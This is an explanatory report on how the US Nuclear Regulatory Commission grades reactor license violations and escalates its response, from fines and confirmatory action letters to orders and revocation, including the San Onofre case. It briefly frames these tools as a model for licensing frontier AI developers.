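# How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightens reactor licenses after violations, and what AI licensing could borrow

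## How reactor licenses work and what the NRC can do after a violation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. Congress created it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, but most of its powers come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A company needs an NRC license to run a reactor. The license holder, or "licensee", has duties that last as long as it holds the license.

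When a licensee breaks a rule, the NRC can fine it or, at the extreme, revoke its license. The agency often takes intermediate measures, such as getting the licensee to promise repairs, writing new obligations into the license, or keeping a reactor shut until the licensee has dealt with a list of problems. These measures matter to people who want governments to license developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI models. A regulator that could only fine or ban a developer would often have to choose between a penalty that is too weak and one that is too drastic.

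### What a license contains

The main text of a reactor license is fairly short. It names the licensee and the plant, caps the reactor's power, and sets license conditions, such as a duty to keep up an approved fire protection program. Most of the operating detail is in an attachment, the technical specifications, which state the limits within which operators must keep the reactor, the safety equipment that must be in working order, and how often staff must test it. Under these specifications, if an emergency diesel generator fails, the operators must get it working again within a set time or shut the reactor down.

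Some specifications cover staff conduct. According to *2025 Reactor Actions*, the NRC cited the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in March 2025 under a specification on written procedures, because a licensed operator had repeatedly browsed non-work websites while on watch in the control room.

Five sections of the Atomic Energy Act supply the powers that matter here:

- Section 161 lets the NRC set safety standards by regulation or order, and carry out inspections and investigations.
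- Section 182 makes technical specifications part of the license and lets the NRC demand further written statements from a licensee at any time.
- Section 186 lets the NRC revoke a license for false statements, for violations, or for facts that would have justified refusing the license in the first place.
- Section 189 gives a hearing, on request, to anyone whose interests a licensing proceeding may affect.
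- Section 234 authorizes fines, which the NRC calls civil penalties.

The NRC's Enforcement Policy of August 2025 distinguishes requirements from commitments. A requirement is legally binding and can be a statute, regulation, license condition, technical specification or order. A commitment is something the licensee has told the NRC it will do, and it is not legally binding by itself. Suppose an operator writes to the NRC that it will replace a set of valves by June, then misses the deadline. If the date appears only in the operator's letter, the NRC can send a "notice of deviation", which asks for an explanation and a new date. If the date is also in a license condition, the operator has committed a violation, and the NRC can impose fines or issue orders. After a safety problem, much of the NRC's work is deciding whether a commitment is enough.

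### Adequate protection

The Act's basic safety standard is "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The Act does not define the phrase, so the NRC sets out what it requires in rules. In announcing its latest Enforcement Policy, the NRC (2026) wrote that adequate protection "is presumptively assured by compliance with the NRC's regulations". Because of this presumption, the NRC does not have to prove separately that each reactor is safe enough, and licensees have a definite standard to meet.

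It is only a presumption, though. In *Response Sheet*, David Wright endorsed a draft of that policy in September 2025 as the NRC's chairman. The draft covers three cases where compliance and safety don't match. First, new information may reveal a hazard that nobody foresaw when the NRC wrote its rules, and the agency can then require more than the rules do. Second, a licensee may be breaking a rule in a way that adds little risk, and the NRC can let the plant keep running. Third, a violation may stem from a breakdown of the licensee's own controls. If the breakdown is bad enough to cast doubt on the licensee's ability to protect the public, the NRC may demand immediate action, including a shutdown.

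That last case explains why the NRC would want to impose conditions. When a pump breaks, the licensee can fix it and the presumption holds again. But if managers didn't notice that the pump was broken, or didn't care, a return to compliance on paper is less reassuring, and the NRC has reason to ask for changes in training, auditing or management that existing rules don't specify.

### Two ways of grading a violation

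NRC staff grade a violation before deciding how to respond. Under "traditional enforcement", they assign a severity level from I, the most severe, to IV. The draft Wright endorsed separates the levels partly by how safety systems were affected. A safety system failing when needed in a serious event indicates Level I. A system being unable to work for an extended period indicates Level II, and for a relatively short period, Level III. Level IV covers violations of more than minor concern that had little or no potential to cause harm. Anything less serious is minor. The licensee must still correct a minor violation, but the NRC normally takes no action and leaves it out of inspection reports.

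Besides actual and potential harm, staff consider whether the violation interfered with the NRC's oversight, for instance through a missing report or a false record, and whether it was willful. A violation is willful if it was deliberate or showed careless disregard for the rules. Willful violations typically get at least Level III even when the technical stakes are low. These factors matter because a few inspectors cannot watch everything at a plant, so the NRC depends on licensees to keep honest records and report their own problems.

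Most violations at operating reactors instead go through the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's program for inspecting reactors and rating their performance. The NRC assesses the risk of each inspector's finding and rates it green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of significance. For findings that bear on reactor accidents, NRC staff have long based the color on how much the problem added to the estimated chance of core damage per year of operation. An increase of less than one in a million is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 explains that a finding need not involve a violation, because inspectors can also write one up when a licensee falls short of a standard it set for itself.

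The NRC still assigns severity levels to reactor violations that had actual consequences, obstructed oversight, were willful, or had no link to an inspection finding. One episode can receive both grades. If a worker willfully skips part of a maintenance job and a safety system stops working as a result, the NRC assigns a severity level to the willful act and a color to the disabled system.

The NRC also uses these colors to help decide how closely to watch a plant afterwards. Of the 95 reactors in the program, 90 were in the top performance category for 2025 and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

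### From a non-cited violation to revocation

The NRC's possible responses run roughly from mild to severe, although it can combine them or skip over some.

| Response | When the NRC uses it | What the licensee faces |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cited violation | Level IV or green, if the licensee is fixing the problem and did not act willfully | Must restore compliance; owes no written reply |
| Notice of violation | More serious cases, and lesser ones that do not qualify as non-cited | Normally must explain the causes, the repairs and the date of full compliance |
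| Civil penalty | Levels I to III; inspection findings only where there were actual consequences | A fine, on top of the notice |
| Confirmatory action letter | A safety concern that the licensee agrees to address | Promises that do not bind by themselves |
| Confirmatory order | The licensee accepts terms, often after mediation | Binding terms, and no right to a hearing |
| Order modifying the license | The NRC decides to impose duties | New binding requirements |
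| Order suspending or revoking the license | The NRC decides that the activity must stop | Loss of permission to operate |

The agency can also issue a demand for information, which requires answers that help it decide whether an order is necessary. It can refer suspected crimes to the Department of Justice.

The NRC calculates fines from a base amount, which is $360,000 for a power reactor in its August 2025 policy. A Level I violation carries the full amount, Level II carries 80 percent ($288,000) and Level III carries 50 percent ($180,000). The policy sets the base by rounding the legal maximum down to the nearest $10,000. The current maximum is $372,240 per violation per day, which would give a base of $370,000, so the printed figure seems slightly out of date. The maximum is unchanged for 2026 because a government shutdown left the Bureau of Labor Statistics without the October 2025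 price data needed for the yearly adjustment, according to the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

Staff adjust the base amount according to how the licensee handled the problem. For a licensee's first non-willful Level III violation in about two years, there is normally no fine if it corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly. Otherwise it pays the base amount. For more serious or repeat violations, staff also consider whether the licensee deserves credit for finding the problem itself. Credit for both finding and correcting the problem normally brings the fine to zero, credit for only one leaves the base amount, and credit for neither doubles it. A doubled Level III fine at a reactor is $360,000. A doubled Level II fine would be $576,000, but the fine for a single violation is capped at the daily maximum of $372,240. The NRC can depart from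 this formula, and it can charge by the day if a licensee knew of a violation of Level III or worse and did not take a clear chance to correct it.

So the formula does more to reward licensees for correcting violations than to punish them for committing them. The draft Wright endorsed also states that fines should not put a licensee out of business or make it less able to operate safely. To stop an activity, the NRC issues an order.

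### Enforcement in 2024 and 2025

The NRC's more serious responses, which it calls "escalated", include notices for violations at Levels I to III, notices tied to white, yellow or red findings, civil penalties and enforcement orders. The agency took 71 such actions in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official figures. The NRC's report for 2024 gives 73, up from 63 in 2023.

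| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated actions | 73 | 71 |
| Notices of violation without a fine | 54 | 56 |
| Notices of violation with a proposed fine | 14 | 12 |
| Orders (2024) or other actions (2025) | 5 | 3 |
| Actions concerning operating reactors | 18 | 23 |
| Total fines proposed | $188,000 | $203,400 |
| Fines proposed against reactor licensees | None | None |

Most of these cases concern users of nuclear materials, such as hospitals and industrial radiographers, rather than power plants. None of the five orders in 2024 suspended or revoked a license. Three were confirmatory orders, one barred a person from NRC-licensed work and one imposed a fine.

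The NRC sees a high share of notices without fines as a good sign, because it suggests that licensees find and fix their own violations. That is a fair reading for materials users, given how the formula works. It is less reliable for reactors, because the Oversight Process handles most of their findings without the formula. A reactor operator can receive several white findings without coming close to a fine, so the absence of fines is weak evidence of good conduct.

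The reactor cases that the NRC lists publicly for 2025 are mostly of this kind. Five of the seven are white findings, three of them about emergency diesel generators and one about dead loudspeakers in the public address system at Watts Bar in Tennessee. The sixth is the Arkansas control room case. The seventh was settled through mediation. The NRC had found six apparent violations after an incident involving a mispositioned reactor vessel valve at Quad Cities in Illinois. The licensee agreed to wide-ranging corrective actions in a confirmatory order, and in return the NRC dropped the citations and any fine.

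### The 2026 policy revision and Executive Order 14300

The NRC's current Enforcement Policy took effect on February 27, 2026. It is a policy statement, not a regulation, so the Commission may depart from it in a particular case. This revision was the broadest in some years. The changes listed on the NRC's *Enforcement Policy* (2025) page from late 2016 to August 2025 mostly adjusted fines for inflation or added interim policies on narrow subjects.

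Much of the new policy text covers matters unrelated to reactor operation, such as lost radioactive sources and spent fuel storage, but a few changes affect reactor licensees. Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* notes that the policy now explicitly bases a fine on the amount in force when the NRC assesses it, not when the violation happened, and gives clearer guidance on credit for finding and correcting a problem. The Commission also put in writing its longstanding expectation that a mediated settlement should normally bring more thorough corrective action than ordinary enforcement would. The NRC updated its staff manual to match in July, and its *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) lists the mediation expectation among the major changes.

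The revision also removed the descriptions of what each finding color means, which lets the Commission redefine the colors elsewhere without revising the policy. The wording was already changing. NRC notices from January to September 2025 describe a white finding as having "low-to-moderate" safety significance, while the December notice to Watts Bar describes the significance as "low".

Most of the revision predates the Trump administration's deregulation. NRC staff took public comment on the changes in December 2020. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the Commission's approval in November 2025. The Commission also asked staff to propose separately any further changes that the president's program called for.

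That program rests on Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), criticizes the NRC for guarding against remote risks at too high a cost and directs it to rewrite its regulations wholesale, with final rules due within 18 months. Three of the instructions concern enforcement. The NRC must revise the Reactor Oversight Process to cut "unnecessary burdens", must set a high threshold for requiring design changes after a reactor's construction has begun, and must streamline its public hearings.

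The order does not change the NRC's power to modify, suspend or revoke a license. An executive order cannot amend the Atomic Energy Act, and this one expressly preserves the authority that the law gives to agencies. The NRC is, however, rewriting the rules and procedures around that power, and that work was unfinished well into 2026. In May the NRC (2026) reported that it had completed five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more, with the reactor oversight rule still in development. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026), one proposal covering operational oversight was open for comment until November 9, which left two weeks before the president's deadline. The hearing reforms moved faster. *Up & Atom*, Morgan Lewis' nuclear law blog, reports a final rule in November that shortens the deadlines in contested cases.

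The NRC adjusted its inspections without waiting for the oversight rule. In the same May statement, it said it had "rebalanced" the Oversight Process to match the industry's actual safety performance. With 90 of 95 reactors in the top category, that suggests lighter inspection. The NRC finds most of the violations it acts on through inspections and investigations, so a fall in enforcement numbers after 2025 could mean that reactors are running better or only that the NRC is inspecting them less.

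## Confirming a licensee's promises in a letter

In a confirmatory action letter (CAL), the NRC records what a licensee has agreed to do about a safety concern. These commitments are not legally binding, but the NRC has relied on CALs in some serious reactor cases, including the long shutdowns that began at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002 and at San Onofre in California in 2012.

Staff follow the Enforcement Manual, their working guide to the Enforcement Policy. The manual is internal guidance, and the NRC notes that an enforcement action stays valid even if staff depart from the manual. The October 2024 edition describes the CAL procedure in detail (NRC, 2024). Judging by its change notices, the NRC has made only small changes to that chapter since.

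### From the first phone call to the signature

Staff first decide whether the problem is serious enough for a letter. Under the 2024 manual, they need a sound technical or regulatory basis for the actions they want, and the letter must serve "to remove significant concerns about health and safety, safeguards, or the environment". (Safeguards are controls against the loss or theft of nuclear material.) The manual also limits letters to cases where staff would probably issue an order if the licensee refused. Without that limit, staff could use letters to get improvements they had no grounds to require.

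A licensee might agree to almost any action that would help, such as an independent audit, better training, new procedures, extra maintenance or a study of why a component failed. It might agree to stop operating until the NRC approves a restart. A CAL can also confirm that a licensee will follow rules that already bind it.

One use of a confirmatory action letter (CAL) applies mainly to hospitals and industrial users of radioactive material. Unlike a reactor's technical specifications, their licenses may contain a condition that doesn't say what the licensee must do after a breach or how long it has to act. If the licensee breaches that condition, a CAL can record temporary protective measures, which may spare it an immediate shutdown.

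Staff then discuss the actions with the licensee, which has to agree to them. The NRC accepts that this may take some negotiation, but it has more leverage, since a licensee that refuses can expect an order. Agreeing lets the licensee avoid a binding requirement and keep some freedom to change the schedule later.

Sometimes the licensee starts the process by sending the NRC a plan. Staff can answer with a short CAL accepting it, though they are not supposed to do this routinely. At San Onofre, this took four days, according to the *Memorandum and Order* (2013) of the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of administrative judges within the NRC. The licensee sent its plan on Friday, March 23, 2012. Staff confirmed the details by telephone on Monday and issued the CAL on Tuesday.

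The letter follows a standard form. Staff must include:

- the concern, with how and when it came to light
- a record of the conversation, including the date, the main people involved and whether they spoke by phone or met
- each action the licensee has agreed to, with a completion date where one makes sense
- the licensee's duties to report back to the NRC
- a warning that the NRC may still issue an order, or take enforcement action over the violation that led to the letter
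- a notice that the letter and any reply will be public

When a regional office writes the letter, its regional administrator signs it. If the letter concerns an operating reactor, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation at headquarters, or someone the director names, must concur first. The director of the Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response must also concur if the letter deals with security. When a headquarters office writes the letter, that office's director signs it after coordinating with the region.

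The Office of Enforcement expects staff to consult it before they issue a confirmatory action letter (CAL), but it does not have to concur, and staff consult the agency's lawyers only as needed. For an order, staff must coordinate with both, which probably explains much of why a CAL is faster. The NRC sends the letter by certified or express mail, then makes it public where possible, normally without a press release.

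### Which parts of the letter are binding

A licensee that breaks a promise in a CAL has not committed a violation. Its duties to report are another matter, because they rest on the NRC's power under section 182 to demand written statements. Under the standard form, the licensee must tell the NRC in writing if:

- it understands the agreement differently from the way the letter describes it
- it cannot finish on schedule, in which case it must give a new schedule
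- it intends to change or drop a promised action, and it must say so beforehand
- it has completed the actions

Ignoring one of these duties is a violation like any other, but a licensee may legally fall short of its promises as long as it tells the NRC. For example, suppose an operator has promised to inspect some pipes by June 1. It breaks no rule if it writes in May that the inspection will slip to August, but it commits a violation if it misses the date without telling the NRC.

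That freedom has limits in practice, because the NRC can respond to a broken promise in several ways. The mildest is a notice of deviation, which staff normally attach to an inspection report. In it, the NRC asks the licensee to explain the deviation, say how it will avoid a repeat, and give a new date. Regional staff can usually send a notice without involving the Office of Enforcement, but that office's director must approve any notice about a deviation from the final safety analysis report, the licensee's main technical description of the plant and its safety.

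The NRC can respond more toughly by issuing an order that turns the promises into requirements, so that missing the next date is a violation. If the broken promise makes the NRC doubt that it can rely on the licensee at all, it can instead issue a demand for information. The licensee must then explain under oath, normally within 20 days, why the NRC should still have confidence in it. Staff are supposed to use a demand only when a poor answer would probably lead to an order or other enforcement action.

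After a licensee signs a CAL, the NRC can still cite and fine it for the original violation, and the manual says CALs are not a routine substitute for compliance. But if a violation continues while the licensee carries out temporary measures that the NRC has accepted, the agency would not normally take further action over it.

### When staff should issue an order instead

The NRC tells staff to issue an order in place of a CAL in four situations:

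- The licensee clearly will not agree to actions that staff consider necessary.
- There is an "integrity issue", presumably meaning doubt about the licensee's honesty.
- There is some likelihood that the licensee will not keep its promises.
- Staff have concluded that a CAL will not achieve the result they want.

Staff should also consider an order whenever they need a binding requirement. They must use one to remove a person from licensed work or restrict what that person may do. An order lets the person ask for a hearing, which a CAL does not.

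These rules reserve CALs for licensees that the staff trust. That is sensible because a CAL depends on the licensee's promises, but trust can be hard to judge. A serious violation may itself cast doubt on a licensee's management, and staff may have only days to decide whether to take its word. The manual offers no checklist or score for trustworthiness. Staff can reduce the risk by sending a CAL first to get quick action, then issuing an order once they know more.

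### How the letters have changed since 1974

*Audit of NRC's Use of Confirmatory Action Letters* (2012), by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, traces these letters to 1974, about when the NRC was created. The agency then called them Immediate Action Letters. They confirmed that a recipient would take certain steps, and in some cases that it would stop operating until it had understood and fixed a problem. The NRC renamed them Confirmatory Action Letters in 1982.

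For some years, NRC staff treated confirmatory action letters (CALs) as short-term measures. If repairs looked likely to take more than 30 days, the guidance was to consider issuing an order to confirm the licensee's promises. The NRC revisited this practice in 1992, after a case involving a company called Wrangler Laboratories raised the question of whether a licensee could lose its license for breaking a promise in a CAL. The Commission told staff to look into the question.

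James Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations, replied that October in *Staff Guidance on the Use of Confirmatory Action Letters* (1992). Under the guidance, breaking a promise would not in itself be a violation. The NRC could still put the promises into an order, and violating the order could then support further enforcement action. A licensee could lose its license, but only after such an order. The guidance also introduced the standard form, with the reporting duties under section 182.

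The same guidance dropped the 30-day limit. Taylor still wanted staff to consider an order when performance problems would keep a plant shut for a long time and the NRC wanted a say in the restart. In urgent cases, staff could start with a CAL and then consider replacing it with an order. Taylor explicitly ruled out relying on a CAL if the NRC wanted its approval of a restart to be a binding requirement. The 2024 chapter on CALs has no separate advice on long shutdowns.

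Approval became stricter over the same period. In 1992, a division director in a regional office could sign a CAL if the regional administrator delegated the job, and a phone call to headquarters was normally enough coordination. By 2024, the regional administrator was supposed to sign every regional CAL, and reactor letters needed formal concurrence from headquarters.

The NRC most recently changed the definition of a CAL. The old definition, which dates from before 1992, required a CAL to "remove significant concerns". In the draft policy that Wright endorsed in September 2025, a CAL confirms a voluntary agreement to take actions that "mitigate specific concerns". The Commission approved the draft that November, subject to edits. In its July 2026 change notice, the NRC reported that it had removed references to the CAL definition from the manual because the policy had updated the definition.

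If the draft wording survived the edits, the threshold is lower on paper, because a concern can be specific without being significant and a licensee can mitigate it without removing it. It is less clear whether practice has changed. The NRC left the definition out when it summarized the policy revision in the Federal Register in February 2026, and it filed the July change to the manual under "minor". That looks more like an editorial cleanup than a decision to send letters about smaller problems. "Mitigate" is arguably also more accurate, since a promise to run extra inspections reduces a concern without ending it.

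The test of whether staff would otherwise issue an order probably matters more than the definition. As long as staff apply some version of it, the new definition shouldn't make much difference. The test has softened a little, from problems on which staff "would not hesitate" to issue an order in 1992 to problems on which they "would likely" issue one by 2024.

### The Inspector General's 2012 audit

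The Inspector General's audit is the most detailed public check on how the NRC uses CALs. From May to November 2011, auditors compared the letters issued between January 2000 and April 2011, about 195 in total or roughly 17 a year, with the agency's written guidance. They also interviewed the staff responsible for CALs in every regional and headquarters office that the agency identified.

The letters covered a wide range of problems. One reactor licensee had inattentive security guards. A medical licensee had a broken lock and no radiation safety officer. One letter went to a real estate company that had no NRC license, after unlicensed tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, turned up in a building.

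The auditors found that offices often did not follow the procedure. Several letters to reactor licensees lacked the required concurrence from the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, and several letters about security lacked concurrence from the security office. The auditors did not give an exact count for either group.

Record-keeping was worse. Each office was supposed to keep a list of its CALs, with the recipient, the reason and the actual or expected completion date for the work. None kept a complete list, and some didn't track their letters at all. Some relied on the NRC's general document library, where staff had filed CALs under different descriptions. The auditors found more letters than the offices had reported, along with duplicate tracking numbers. They also had trouble finding the letters that close a CAL once the licensee has done the work.

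The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the agency could not tell promptly whether recipients of confirmatory action letters (CALs) had met all their commitments. This matters more for a CAL than for an order, because breaking a promise in a CAL has no automatic legal consequence. The NRC has to notice the broken promise and choose to react.

The NRC's Office of Enforcement had already audited CALs in 2004 and found some of the same tracking and numbering problems. It had no clear authority over other offices' letters, so little changed, and by 2011 it had forgotten the audit.

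The Inspector General recommended a central office to oversee CALs, consistent guidance, periodic audits and an agency-wide tracking system, and NRC management agreed. By 2024 the manual had put the Office of Enforcement in charge of guidance, tracking and audits, and every CAL had to go into the agency's enforcement database. The NRC replaced that database with a newer one in December 2025. The manual now states clearly that people and companies without a license can receive a CAL. The older guidance was inconsistent on this.

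These changes address most of the auditors' criticisms, at least on paper. The Office of Enforcement still doesn't have to concur before another office issues or closes a CAL, so it can monitor the process but can't stop a bad letter. The audit examined only the administration of CALs and did not measure how often licensees kept their promises or whether plants became safer when they did.

### San Onofre, 2012 to 2013

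The San Onofre case tested how much the NRC can do through a CAL before it is in effect changing a license. Southern California Edison ran the plant, which had two working reactors, Units 2 and 3. Each reactor had two steam generators, large heat exchangers in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them. The tubes also keep the reactor's radioactive water away from the rest of the plant.

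Edison replaced the steam generators between 2009 and 2011. The new ones, made by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had 9,727 tubes each, 377 more than before, and a different tube support system. Edison treated the replacements as like-for-like, which under NRC rules meant that it did not need a license amendment.

On January 31, 2012, operators at Unit 3 detected a leak of about 82 gallons a day from a steam generator tube and shut the reactor down. Edison had already shut Unit 2 for refueling. In each of Unit 3's steam generators, inspectors found more than 150 tubes that had worn against adjacent tubes. More than 100 of the worn tubes in each generator had lost at least 35 percent of their wall thickness, the point at which the technical specifications require a licensee to plug a tube. According to an expert for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, eight tubes failed pressure tests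 in March.

Edison concluded that fast-moving steam had made the tubes vibrate from side to side until they hit each other. It acknowledged that nobody had seen wear from this kind of vibration in such generators before. Unit 2 was in much better condition, with only one pair of tubes worn this way.

The CAL of March 27 confirmed that Edison would investigate, make repairs and report to the NRC. Under the letter, Edison also could not restart either reactor until NRC staff had reviewed its restart reports and given permission. In October Edison submitted its plan for Unit 2. It had plugged about 3 percent of the tubes and proposed to run the reactor at no more than 70 percent power, then shut it down for another inspection after no more than 150 days of operation.

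Friends of the Earth had asked for a hearing in June 2012, arguing that the CAL and the process for resolving it amounted to a license amendment and that section 189 therefore entitled the public to an opportunity for a hearing. Edison and the NRC staff disagreed. In November the Commission sent the question to the licensing board.

Before the board ruled, Edison weakened its own case. In April 2013 it applied for a license amendment to temporarily limit Unit 2 to 70 percent power and change the related technical specifications on tube integrity. Its October plan had included the same power limit as a self-imposed restriction.

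On May 13, 2013, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board ruled for Friends of the Earth, holding that the confirmatory action letter (CAL) process was a "de facto" license amendment proceeding and therefore came with an opportunity for a hearing. The board was mainly concerned with Edison's plan to restart Unit 2 and the staff's possible approval of it. *ASLB*, the NRC's announcement of the decision, describes it as applying to "this particular" CAL process, so the ruling did not turn every CAL into a license amendment.

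The ruling stood for less than seven months. On June 7, the last day for appeals, Edison told the NRC that it would not try to restart either reactor. A week later, NRC staff asked the Commission to vacate the ruling (cancel its legal effect) because there was no longer anything to decide (NRC, 2013). Staff closed the CAL on August 1, a little over 16 months after issuing it.

The commissioners granted the request in December, in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2013). They explained that they normally vacate a ruling when events end a case before anyone can review it. They took no position on whether the board had been right. A board ruling that the Commission has not reviewed doesn't bind later boards anyway. The chairman, Allison Macfarlane, dissented in part, according to the NRC (2013) transcript.

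Friends of the Earth (2013) linked Edison's decision to close the plant to the board's ruling, arguing that further legal challenges would have caused delay. The timing fits, but the group had an interest in that explanation. Both reactors had also been shut down for over a year, and Edison had not yet submitted a restart plan for Unit 3. The ruling may have contributed to the closure without being the main cause.

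### Should the NRC be able to avoid a hearing?

Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council thought the ruling should stand. Their *Joint Answer* (2013) argued that the board had settled legal points that went beyond San Onofre. The groups' underlying worry was that if NRC staff and a licensee could use a CAL to agree on new terms for running a reactor, they could bypass the right to take part that Congress gave the public. The two sides negotiate a CAL between themselves, and outsiders normally see it only once it is finished.

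A hearing could also have helped clarify the facts. Friends of the Earth (2013) wanted sworn testimony from expert witnesses, under rules of evidence. One of Edison's contractors thought that the worn tubes in Unit 2 had been too close together, while other Edison analyses assumed that the damaging vibration seen in Unit 3 could also occur in Unit 2 at full power. Whether limiting power to 70 percent would prevent that vibration was a technical question with serious consequences, and there was no operating history to help answer it.

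The best argument for issuing CALs without hearings is speed. At San Onofre, the NRC had Edison's written agreement within four days of receiving its plan. The hearing process took almost 11 months just to settle whether the public had a right to a hearing. Many CALs also deal with small, practical matters that don't warrant a hearing, such as a medical licensee's broken lock. Licensees might also be slower to sign if each letter exposed them to a lawsuit-like proceeding.

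These arguments are mostly about different stages. Speed is a good reason to let the NRC keep a reactor shut by letter, because waiting for a hearing could be dangerous and the public loses little when a licensee agrees to do less than its license allows. Speed is a much weaker reason to skip a hearing on the restart. By the time Edison submitted its plan for Unit 2, the reactor had been idle for nine months, and the staff were still reviewing the plan seven months later. If a licensee wants to run a reactor on terms that its license doesn't cover, the case for a hearing is about as strong as it is for any other license amendment.

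The NRC's 2024 manual similarly states that neither a CAL nor the work needed to close one is a license amendment, and that anything that does amount to an amendment must go through the separate amendment process. But the licensee and the NRC staff are the first to judge whether something amounts to an amendment, and at San Onofre both opposed a hearing. The NRC commissioners accepted that the same legal question might come up again at another plant, but they put off answering it until then.

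## Changing a license by order

When a licensee won't agree to the steps the NRC wants, or the NRC needs more than a promise, the agency can issue an order. The licensee must obey the order even if it disagrees, and may face fines or criminal penalties if it disobeys. The procedure is in 10 CFR 2.202, under *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

The NRC amended the section in March 2026, apparently just to cover reactors licensed under part 53, a new set of rules written largely for advanced designs. The deadlines below are as of July 2026, and the NRC's November rule on contested hearings may have shortened some of them.

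### The steps in section 2.202

The NRC opens a case by serving an order on the licensee. The order must state the action, the grounds for it, the issues that a hearing could consider and the effective date. The grounds are often violations, but they can also be "potentially hazardous conditions" or any other facts that the NRC thinks justify the action.

The licensee normally has 20 days from the date of the order to answer under oath. It must admit or deny each allegation and set out the facts and law it relies on. If it does not consent to the order, it must also explain why the NRC should not have issued it. It can demand a hearing on all or part of the order within the same 20 days. Anyone else the order may harm can also ask for a hearing but must meet the NRC's general requirements for joining a case, which include showing a stake in the outcome and raising a specific dispute.

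If the licensee requests a hearing, the order normally doesn't take effect until the hearing is over. If it doesn't request one, the order takes effect the day after the deadline. A licensee can also consent to the order, either in its answer or beforehand, often after mediation. It then gives up the right to a hearing and to contest the agreed terms in court, and the order has the same force as one issued after a hearing.

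Orders go through more internal checks than confirmatory action letters. The NRC's 2024 Enforcement Manual requires staff to send every order to headquarters, where the agency's lawyers must state that they have no legal objection. The lawyers and the technical office responsible for the subject each get 10 working days to comment, though staff are supposed to speed up urgent orders. The NRC publishes all orders in the Federal Register and issues a press release for most of them.

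If the NRC isn't sure it needs an order, it can first send a demand for information under section 2.204. Licensees must answer, but recipients without a license can choose whether to. A demand carries no right to a hearing. The NRC used to ask these questions in an "order to show cause", and recipients could request a hearing on that.

In February 1990, the commissioners agreed to separate demands for information from orders, according to *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders*, a memo by the NRC's secretary (Chilk, 1990). They reasoned that the Atomic Energy Act provides for hearings when the NRC moves to modify, suspend or revoke a license, and that having to answer questions doesn't change a license. This reversed two earlier NRC decisions. The commissioners also wanted staff to stop calling these demands "orders", because the word might lead people to expect a hearing.

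### Modifying, suspending and revoking

The NRC modifies a license when it wants a change in equipment, procedures, staff or management controls. In November 1983, for example, it learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were carrying out normal shutdowns by "scramming" control rods individually, or inserting them rapidly one at a time. The agency responded with its *Order Modifying License Effective Immediately*. Most orders become part of the license, so the new duties can last as long as the license does.

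A suspension stops all or part of the licensed activity. The NRC can use one to remove a threat to public safety or to halt construction of a plant. It does not ordinarily suspend an activity over a non-willful violation that the licensee has adequately corrected.

The NRC can revoke a license if the licensee is unable or unwilling to follow the rules, refuses to correct a violation, ignores a notice that requires a reply or won't pay its fees. It can issue a cease and desist order to anyone who continues an unauthorized activity after a warning.

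Since 1991, the NRC has also been able to issue orders to people and companies that don't hold a license. It can ban a person from licensed work, normally for no more than five years, or until the person meets a condition such as completing training. Some orders also require people to notify the NRC when they return to the industry. Under the manual, staff should not alert a reactor operator that it has hired such a person, because the order allows the person to work again and they might lose the job if the operator were warned. Inspectors are supposed to look discreetly at the part of the plant where the person works.

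### Orders that do not need a violation

NRC staff distinguish enforcement orders, which mostly restore compliance after a violation, from safety and security orders, which add requirements because the existing ones aren't enough. Both kinds follow section 2.202. Enforcement orders normally come from the director of the Office of Enforcement or someone the director names, while safety orders come from the directors of technical offices, such as the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation.

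The best-known safety orders followed the Fukushima accident in Japan. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the fuel in three reactors melted. On March 12, 2012, the NRC issued three orders to US reactor licensees. One required equipment and plans for keeping fuel cool after an extreme natural event. Another required reliable vents to relieve pressure in the containment buildings of certain older boiling water reactors. The third required better instruments for measuring the water level in spent fuel pools.

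The NRC had learned that its rules gave too little protection against a disaster that struck several reactors at once. It did not accuse these licensees of breaking any rules, but new information of this kind overrides the presumption that compliance means adequate protection. The NRC used orders because writing a regulation takes much longer. It did not put most of the equipment, planning and instrument requirements into a general rule until 2019.

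### The backfit rule and why consent removes it

Safety orders can be expensive even for licensees that have done nothing wrong. The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, limits the NRC's power to impose such costs. A backfit is a new or changed requirement that makes a licensee alter an existing plant's equipment, design, procedures or organization. The NRC normally has to show that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that the extra protection justifies the cost.

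The rule has long had exceptions. The NRC doesn't need to weigh costs when it makes a licensee comply with its license, the regulations, or its written commitments. Nor does it when a change is necessary for adequate protection, which the Act treats as a minimum that licensees must meet regardless of cost. In urgent cases, staff can impose the change first and write the justification afterwards.

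The NRC used the backfit rule's adequate protection exception for two of the three Fukushima orders. It did not find that the third, on fuel pool instruments, was needed for adequate protection, and the commissioners instead exempted that order from the rule. The rule therefore constrains the staff more than it constrains the commissioners.

After a violation, the rule matters most when the NRC wants more than a return to compliance. Suppose a licensee has skipped some required valve tests. An order to do the tests only enforces an existing duty. But if the NRC also orders the licensee to pay outside auditors to review its whole maintenance department for five years, the agency may have to justify the cost or show that adequate protection depends on the audits.

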